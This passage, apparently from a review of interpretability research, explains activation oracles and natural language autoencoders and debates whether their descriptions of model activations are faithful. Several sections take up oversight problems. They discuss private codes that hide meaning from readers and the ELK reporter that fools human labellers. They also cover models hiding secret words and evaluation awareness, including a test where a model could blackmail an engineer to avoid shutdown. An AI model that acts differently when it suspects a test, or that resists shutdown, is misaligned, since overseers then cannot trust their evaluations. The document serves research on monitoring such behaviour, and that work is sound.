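**h** + ‖**h**‖ **v** / ‖**v**‖.

The second term has the direction of **v** and the length of **h**, so vectors from different layers all arrive at a suitable size.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models fine-tuned to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles had not seen activations from any fine-tuned model, and the prompts did not contain the secret word. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that reads a model's internals. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a person's name. When asked for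 facts such as the person's favourite food, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained version.

These results show that oracles can find information that is absent from the text, but their individual answers are unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong and were never trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found that many answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that asking for more detail produced confident but made-up answers. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which an oracle trained mostly to predict nearby tokens works out the text and answers from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) used training tasks that text inversion could not solve and that drew on the original model's own writing.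 This brought modest but significant improvements.

Even with better data, researchers can train these models only on information they already know an activation contains (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They have to hope that the skill carries over to information they did not deliberately put there. The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian can make a plausible guess without reading the activation.

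### The round trip

An NLA consists of a verbalizer, which writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, called the target, which stays unchanged. An NLA is not asked questions, and the main stage of its training uses no correct answers.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The activation, scaled by a constant, replaces the embedding of one token in the prompt, and the verbalizer then generates the description. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned affine map converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

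Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor, **a** an activation scaled to length 1, and *t* a description sampled from *V*(**a**). Training tries to minimize

loss = average of ‖**a** − *R*(*t*)‖²

over many activations and descriptions. Suppose guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.80 and the NLA gives 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70. If the reconstruction also has length 1, its squared distance from **a** is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so an error of 0.24 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.88. The similarity looks better than the FVE because all activations share a common part that even the average gets right.

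Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable if they simply started from two copies of the target, because the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore began with a warm start:

1. Cut off a text at a random point and record the target's activation at the last token.
2. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the text up to that point and describe the four or five features most important for predicting what comes next.
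3. Train the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation.
4. Train the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

One text broke off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Opus 4.5 wrote that the name had to be completed, that the text was a formal historical chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. After the warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

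Unlike the answers in the oracles' training data, the summaries are not known to be correct. Opus 4.5 received the text but not the activation, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The warm start gives the verbalizer a way of writing and a first guess at the content, which the next stage has to correct.

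### Reinforcement learning and regression

In the main stage, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the verbalizer's descriptions, with squared error as the loss.

The verbalizer can't learn this way because it chooses separate words, which can't be varied by small amounts to measure a slope. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls. For the open models, the method samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares them. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. The average is 0.25, so training makes the last two descriptions more likely and the first two less likely, with the strongest adjustments for the best and the worst. Over many activations, the verbalizer learns to produce whatever kind of text lowers the reconstruction error.

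Both models train on every batch, but each verbalizer update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer. FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

A higher FVE does not guarantee a more informative description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only a little. On one set of classification questions, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

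### What keeps the text readable

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could achieve the same loss with a private code, such as "Tuesday" for snow. They could also achieve a low loss if the verbalizer copied out the original text, since the reconstructor could then process it much as the target did. A person could read that copy but wouldn't learn from it what the activation contains.

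The warm start is the main safeguard against a private code. It starts both models on ordinary English descriptions, so the reconstructor already responds to words in their usual senses. If the verbalizer stopped using words in those senses, reconstructions would at first get worse. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose. A second safeguard is a KL divergence penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

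The descriptions contain fewer than 500 tokens and the activations came from longer texts, so the verbalizer can copy only part of a text. It sometimes quotes the original, but more often writes quotations that only resemble it.

These safeguards influence training but don't guarantee the outcome. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code in their NLAs, but they expect that enough further training would produce one. Because of the warm start, the descriptions also keep the short paragraphs and topic headings of Opus 4.5's summaries.

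### The cost

For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The trained NLA works for only one layer of one model. Running it also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations. SAEs and linear probes take far less compute to run.

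Describing an activation takes less compute with the open models. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that the released verbalizers write 130 tokens per activation on average. They generated 4.7 million descriptions to learn which positions are worth describing when someone is looking for a particular threat, such as instructions hidden in a document. A simple ranking based on a token's place in the conversation usually worked better than measurements of the model's computation. On three of four datasets, describing the top 5% of positions found the threat almost as often as describing all of them. The ranking requires labelled examples of each threat, so it is less useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

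### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6, using the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before the model had written the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

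A description can mention a rabbit because carrots suggest one, whether or not the model is planning a rhyme. To test the plan, the researchers edited the description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into an intervention:

1. In the description, change "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. Run the original and the edited description through the reconstructor.
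3. Subtract the first result from the second to get a direction **d**.
4. At the line break, add **d** to the model's real activation **a**, which gives **a** + α‖**a**‖ **d** / ‖**d**‖.

The number α sets the strength of the change. Using the difference between the two reconstructions cancels out errors common to both. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

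This worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

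The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention might have made that word more likely without affecting any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula and steered the model with the resulting direction. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random direction. The edit did not name any number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

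### Russian replies to English questions

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" doesn't seem to have caused the switch, because the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

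They then searched the descriptions from five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as a non-native speaker whose real language was, say, Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and found some in the training data.

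The descriptions alone would have been weak evidence for this, because they only contained mentions of a language, and people came up with the idea that the data was faulty. But the researchers could check that idea without trusting the NLA, and it was right. They doubt that an oracle would have helped them find it, because they would not have known to ask about the user's nationality.

### Chalnev's version

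*Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes nearly the same method, which Chalnev developed independently. Chalnev trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, using a supervised warm-up, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. Descriptions could be up to 128 tokens long, and reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had already proposed a similar round-trip design in 2023.

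Chalnev was more sceptical. A reconstruction was specific enough to identify its own activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but the descriptions were mostly guesses at the surrounding text. For a story about Alice giving apples to Bob, one described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions and compared its answers with those of linear probes on the activations.

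| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Language identification | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The last result is close to chance, but it rose to 78.5% when the training texts included several languages. In simple arithmetic, a probe found the first digit of every two-digit answer in the activations, while the verbalizer's descriptions included it only 52% of the time.

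Chalnev attributes this to the training, which rewards the verbalizer for writing anything that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, even if it doesn't report what the activation means. A good guess at the original text is enough. The verbalizer can also reason from the text it has guessed, so its description of a half-finished calculation may contain an answer it worked out itself.

The same objection applies to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs, though perhaps less strongly. Chalnev's warm-up included predicting the surrounding tokens, which teaches the verbalizer to guess text, while theirs used summaries of what mattered for the next prediction. Chalnev suspects that the round trip reinforces whichever behavior the verbalizer starts with. Nobody has compared the two warm-ups on the same model, and the projects also differed in model size and amount of training.

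Another result suggests that the round trip is not the only way to teach a model to read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained partly finished verbalizers to answer questions, using Pan and colleagues' data. These did better than a model with no earlier training on activations. But models first trained to reproduce the tokens before an activation often did just as well, and took less compute to train.

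### Describing the difference between two models

Researchers have also given verbalizers vectors that did not come from processing text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a verbalizer the directions of SAE features and got reasonable labels for some of them, which they call surprising and very unscientific. Using the reconstructor to turn an existing label back into the feature's direction worked poorly.

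*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studies sums and differences of activations more systematically, using the four open NLAs. It begins with analogies such as "walk" is to "walked" as "jump" is to "jumped". Adding the activations for "walked" and "jump" and subtracting the one for "walk" should give a description that mentions "jumped". Across about 30,000 combinations, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the right word, depending on the model, and almost none named the subtracted word. The combination still produced the answer 77% to 82% of the time in cases where the verbalizer never produced it from the third word ("jump" in this example) alone. The successes therefore don't come only from third words that suggest the answer by themselves, as "Baghdad" suggests Iraq.

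Subtraction is useful for finding out what fine-tuning has changed. The researchers run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and take

**Δ** = **a**(fine-tuned) − **a**(original)

at the same token and layer. Whatever the two activations share cancels out, and the verbalizer describes what is left. They tried this on models that had learned to conceal a secret word in Taboo, with 20 such models for each of the four originals. The prompts were neutral requests, such as one for a bedtime story, and at least some descriptions named the secret word for most of the models.

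The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers that set up the conversation. A transformer's activation at one token can't depend on later tokens, so the activation differences at these tokens are the same for every message. An investigator can read them without writing a clever prompt and before the fine-tuned model produces any text.

Verbalizers mention some words for no good reason, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked how often the descriptions of each model included the other models' secrets. This was rare, except that "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared for nearly every model. The word "book" in a description is therefore weak evidence that "book" is the model's secret.

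Torrielli and colleagues got a similar result without subtracting anything. They applied the verbalizers to 12 fine-tuned models hiding "moon", "ship" or "snow". Where the text was identical for all three words, the right word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of positions and a wrong one at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this, because the same text led to three different answers.

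A verbalizer trained for one model doesn't always work on fine-tuned versions of that model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the FVE stayed about the same or improved for most lightly fine-tuned models. But it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for the Llama 3.3 70B versions on prompts about the secret word, and the NLA for Qwen2.5 7B was unusable on a version that had been further trained extensively on code.

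Differences were also harder to interpret when the change was broader than one word. Three models had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent read the output of each method and guessed what had changed, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. Guesses based on the NLA's descriptions averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle and 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens, which combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. An agent that could only talk to the models averaged 1.80. The NLA's descriptions tended to begin with genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and to mention the subject only in passing. The warm start probably encouraged this, because its prompt listed style and genre among the features to consider.

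Blasi Núñez and colleagues then gave two of the NLAs more reinforcement learning on differences and analogies, with a bonus for descriptions that named the right word. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of descriptions naming the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on models left out of training, while mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Giving the bonus requires knowing the right word during training, a kind of supervision that NLAs were designed to avoid.

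## How a readable translation can be false of the model

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes a thought experiment about a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's locks and alarms, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The system includes a network that predicts what the camera will show. To predict this well, the network may represent facts the camera doesn't show, such as whether a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. People therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the first network's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on situations where they are confident of the answer.

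Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator reports what the first network represents about the diamond. A human simulator works out and reports what a person watching the video would believe.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, picture in front of the lens | No | Yes |

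If the training examples come only from the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score. Adding examples from the third row would not help if the picture fooled the labellers, because they would mark "yes" as correct and reward the human simulator.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts out closer to the second kind of reporter, because its warm start teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude Opus 4.5 guessed from the text alone. Whether it then becomes a translator depends on the reward for reconstruction. Two papers from October 2026 argue that this reward does not require the descriptions to be true.

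### Enough to rebuild an activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterizes what the activation does. In the paper's example, a description lists apologetic words such as "sorry" as the trigger for a state, then adds that the state is the model's decision to soften bad news. If the mention of those words is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the claim about bad news does not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction. An intervention could test the original claim, which implies that the model would soften bad news less without this state.

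When researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description from Claude Opus 4.6 and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructed activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. One could take this as evidence that characterizing words matter. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but deny that it supports the reconstruction score, because the new word led the reconstructor to a different activation and the researchers learned what that activation does from the model's answers.

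Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general result. Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and σ any reversible way of rewriting texts, with σ⁻¹ as its reverse. Build a new NLA whose verbalizer applies σ to everything *V* writes, and whose reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ before doing what *R* does. With the function on the right of each ∘ acting first, the round trip is

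(*R* ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ *V*) = *R* ∘ *V*.

The two NLAs therefore produce identical reconstructions. Suppose σ swaps "rewarded" and "penalized" throughout, and the activation represents that even numbers earn a reward.

| | Original NLA | Swapped NLA |
|---|---|---|
| The verbalizer writes | "Even numbers are rewarded" | "Even numbers are penalized" |
| The reconstructor works from | "Even numbers are rewarded" | "Even numbers are rewarded" |
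| Reconstruction error (invented) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| A reader concludes | Even numbers earn a reward | Even numbers earn a penalty |

The swap has to go both ways, because if the verbalizer wrote "penalized" in both cases, the reconstructor could not undo the change and the error would rise. A reader who knew about the swap would learn as much from the second NLA as from the first. More generally, Denamganaï's second result is that how much readers learn depends on whether they interpret the words as the NLA uses them, which no reconstruction score measures.

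The proof shows that a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) doesn't guarantee a true description, but not that training produces swaps like this one. Denamganaï allows that FVE and usefulness to readers may be correlated in the NLAs that people train. For this pair of words, the steering experiment is evidence against a swap. A swapped NLA would have described the activation with "penalty", and changing that to "reward" would have pushed the model towards odd numbers, the opposite of what a reader would expect.

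Šekrst and Geld propose making this kind of experiment routine. A researcher changes one characterizing claim and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim, which stays marked as unverified. If it does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

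### Measuring confabulation

A confabulation is a fluent claim that its source does not support. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such claims are in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They gave a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each description and the text that produced the activation. DeepSeek split the description into claims and labelled each as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the text, quoting its evidence for the first two labels.

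In a separate test, the same judge received only the description and used it to answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, and to choose the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly | Right continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
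| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The descriptions were informative even though most of their claims were unsupported. One source text gave Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis and, a few words later, as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but they still show that the text was giving someone's real name.

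A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. If a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", a description that mentions the plan may be correct even though the word has not yet appeared. The measured rates of false claims could therefore be too high, but invented names and quotations are still errors.

Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three models with the original recipe and found that the descriptions became more specific during training. To measure this, they had the judge answer a question using either the right description or one from a closely related text with a different answer. The two texts might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At first, the right description made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as likely as the other description did. Within a few hundred training steps, it made it about 3 to 11 times as likely.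 But unsupported claims and badly written passages also became more common as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw the writing get worse for their Claude models, but they found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

### False summaries at the start of training

If reconstruction rewarded true descriptions, training should correct an NLA that starts with false ones. Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 7B in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* They trained one NLA with ordinary summaries from Claude and another with summaries that Claude had made deliberately false. For example, the false summary of an advertisement about Latin American textile art traced the art to Portuguese fishing villages.

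Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that each trained NLA made about 1,000 new texts. It counted claims as plausible if they were true of the text, and it could give partial credit.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, though one's descriptions contained about ten times as many plausible claims as the other's. Training did little to correct the false descriptions and made the ordinary ones worse.

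Training removes text that doesn't help reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes uses up tokens without helping to distinguish one activation from another. But a false claim that varies with the text can help, because the reconstructor can learn which activations tend to go with it.

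The false summaries nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct words about that token may account for most of a false summary's FVE. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, so the exact rates may not hold for larger NLAs.

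### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

A more direct test is to change a single claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this for 1,517 specific claims by the released Qwen NLA, replacing each with a false alternative. The score is

*r* = (*c* − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀),

where *c* is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the real activation, and *c*₀ is the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction, and the unchanged descriptions averaged 0.84. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered it by more than 0.05. With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, the shares were 4.2% and 1.6%.

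Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a related control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

One reason is that many specific facts are hard to find in the activation. Probes recovered them about 6% of the time above chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. A verbalizer that has learned to write specific sentences may therefore have to invent the details.

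Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead of changing them. Deleting true claims about the text raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. They conclude that the reconstructor can partly distinguish true claims from false ones, though the results were too noisy to check individual claims. Šekrst and Geld think the pattern shows that the reconstructor favors words close to the subject, since true claims are usually the closest. If so, a false claim on the right subject can still lower the error, as the Carthage experiments and the false summaries also suggest.

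### Private codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could also share a private code in which, for example, "Tuesday" means snow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes kept the meaning and reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Dingeto likewise found that the Qwen NLA's reconstructions survived paraphrase but collapsed when the content words were hidden.

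These tests would catch the swap of "rewarded" and "penalized". If someone paraphrased "penalized" as "punished", the reconstructor would not reverse its meaning and would rebuild the wrong activation. The tests would miss a code that swapped the two ideas in every wording and every language, though it's hard to see why training would produce one. The results are therefore good evidence that the ordinary meanings of words carry most of the information, but they are not evidence that the claims are true, because a false claim is still false when translated into French.

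Private codes did appear in much smaller NLAs that Dingeto trained on artificial texts. Each text was a fixed template for a story or a marketplace with the blanks filled in, so the correct description was always known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording.

Dingeto confirmed this by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. For the blanks that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not due to a worse reconstructor. One code used a blank whose real value came later in the text, so the activation could not have contained that value. These small networks show that a private code can arise without anyone intending it, but the paraphrase tests suggest that the released NLAs rely on one much less, if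 at all.

### Identification and discrimination

Denamganaï tested whether readers can use descriptions to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. The main experiment used 96 conversations with Qwen2.5 7B and had four steps:

1. A language model read the transcript and wrote a short true account of one aspect of it, such as what the user had asked for.
2. It wrote up to eight rivals by changing one or two claims, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". Checks removed any rival that might also be true.
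3. A judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read the NLA's description of an activation near the end of the conversation and picked the account that matched it.
4. In a separate test, the rivals were true accounts of other conversations.

The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Because the close rivals are edited copies of the true account, a judge can sometimes spot the original without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with a description from the wrong conversation, which gives a floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right description covers:

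gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

With a score of 0.615 and a floor of 0.563, this is 0.052 / 0.437, or 12%.

| The judge read | Score against other conversations | Score against close rivals | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| The NLA's description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |

The descriptions worked well for finding the right conversation but poorly for telling a true account of it from a similar false one. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern with better results, a gain of about 26%. Other translations did no better on Gemma. An activation oracle gave a gain of 19% and the logit lens at most 7%, although the oracle was given only a general request to describe the text, not the specific questions it was trained to answer.

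The verbalizer is not responsible for all of the loss. A linear probe on the Qwen activation gained only 17% against close rivals, and this gain was indistinguishable from zero when the true account was reworded. Much of the detail may have been missing from that activation or stored in a form that a simple probe can't read.

Private codes between a verbalizer and its reconstructor don't explain the loss either. Denamganaï used reconstructors as judges, comparing the activation each one built from the description with those it built from the accounts. The Qwen NLA's own reconstructor did no better than Gemma's, which had never trained with that verbalizer. Gemma's reconstructor had a 12-point advantage on its own NLA's descriptions, but it fell 18 points behind when the true account was reworded, which Denamganaï cannot explain.

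### A hint that no description mentioned

The transcript was enough to answer every question in that experiment. NLAs would be more valuable if they revealed something the transcript leaves out, so Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions show why a model gave an answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, with and without a hint in the prompt. In one example, Qwen answers B without a hint. If the prompt mentions a professor who favours D, it answers D, so the hint changed the answer. If the professor favours B, it answers B, as it would have anyway. In both transcripts the answer matches the hint, and only the run without the hint reveals whether the hint changed the answer.

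A judge that knows the correct answers could use that knowledge to score well on this test, because all the hints that changed an answer pointed to wrong options. Denamganaï therefore also scored the judges on only the cases where the hint was wrong. On either set of cases, no judge that read the descriptions gained more than 8%. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

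The activations did contain information about whether the hint had changed the answer. Given one case where it had and one where it had not, a linear probe ranked them correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, depending on the question set, compared with 50% for guessing. The descriptions covered the question and its topic instead. This is stronger evidence against the NLAs than the lost conversation details, because the probe shows that the missing information was in the activations. But the test covers only two fairly small models and one token position, and descriptions at other positions might have mentioned the hint.

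A verbalizer can also add information that the activation lacks. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2026, cited by Denamganaï) found that verbalizers' descriptions often reflect their own knowledge instead of the target model's, and that existing benchmarks can be solved from the input text alone. Suppose someone has trained a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A verbalizer that detects the tower in an activation might write "Paris" because of its own training, and the description would be false of the model even though the tower is in Paris. The mistake is hard to notice when the two models agree, which they usually do because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target.

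### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs confabulate, and they recommend looking for themes instead of relying on single claims. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check claims from the NLA for Opus 4.6 against the source texts. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of the claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of those about people or things in the text and 24% of those about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually still related to the text's subject. For example, the NLA's output for a text on Korean historical records included the name of a real chronicle that the text did not mention.

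Repetition also helps identify true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. This makes sense if real content persists from token to token while invented details vary. But repetition can also come from the verbalizer's own tendencies, as when the word "book" appeared in descriptions of nearly every model in the Taboo experiments.

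These checks cover only claims about the input text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods for claims about the model's processing. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. Tracing the model's features, as in the Dallas experiment, supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

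Šekrst and Geld agree that this is the right way to use an NLA, but they worry that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour such as arithmetic and hardest for hidden goals and deception, which are the main reasons for wanting such a tool.

### Evidence about evaluation awareness

The dispute is clearest for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it expected a test. In one such test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning any suspicion of a test, but the NLA produced descriptions of the scenario as constructed and manipulative.

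Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker. For each transcript, they described 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests and real use | More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 tests, and 4% (2 of 50) in real coding sessions |
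| Steering towards or away from awareness | The measure rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
| More realistic prompts | The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though some differences were within noise |

On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never mentioned being tested. The two coding sessions that counted as aware were conversations about designing tests, so even these were not random errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect awareness that a model does not express.

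The researchers do not treat the percentages as the strength of the model's belief, and the percentages depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If each token's description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% of transcripts would count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested, partly because the 50 tokens often did not include the relevant passage.

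Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but they don't accept that the experiments show this state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would also be more common in tests, and would also weaken when someone made the prompts more realistic. The evidence fits more than one label, as it did for the feature that could be labelled "wolf" or "snow".

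The result of the steering experiment is harder to explain by the prompt's format, because the experiment changed the model's activations and left the prompt alone. The researchers calculated the steering direction from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. But this direction might represent the topic of testing rather than the belief that a test is under way. The results are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to testing. To show that it is a belief, researchers could use cases where only the topic or only the test is present, such as a real user who pastes in a benchmark question and a test that looks like an ordinary conversation.

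### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to a gap in the reconstruction reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities but does not improve the best reconstruction. If the reconstructor always outputs (1, 0), its squared errors for the four directions are 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. If the activation is known to be horizontal, the same output gives errors of 0 and 4, which also average 2.

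In general, the lowest achievable error for vectors of length 1 is

2 − 2‖**μ**‖,

where **μ** is the average of the activations that fit the description. The average of left and right is zero, as is the average of all four directions, so training gives the verbalizer no reason to write "horizontal".

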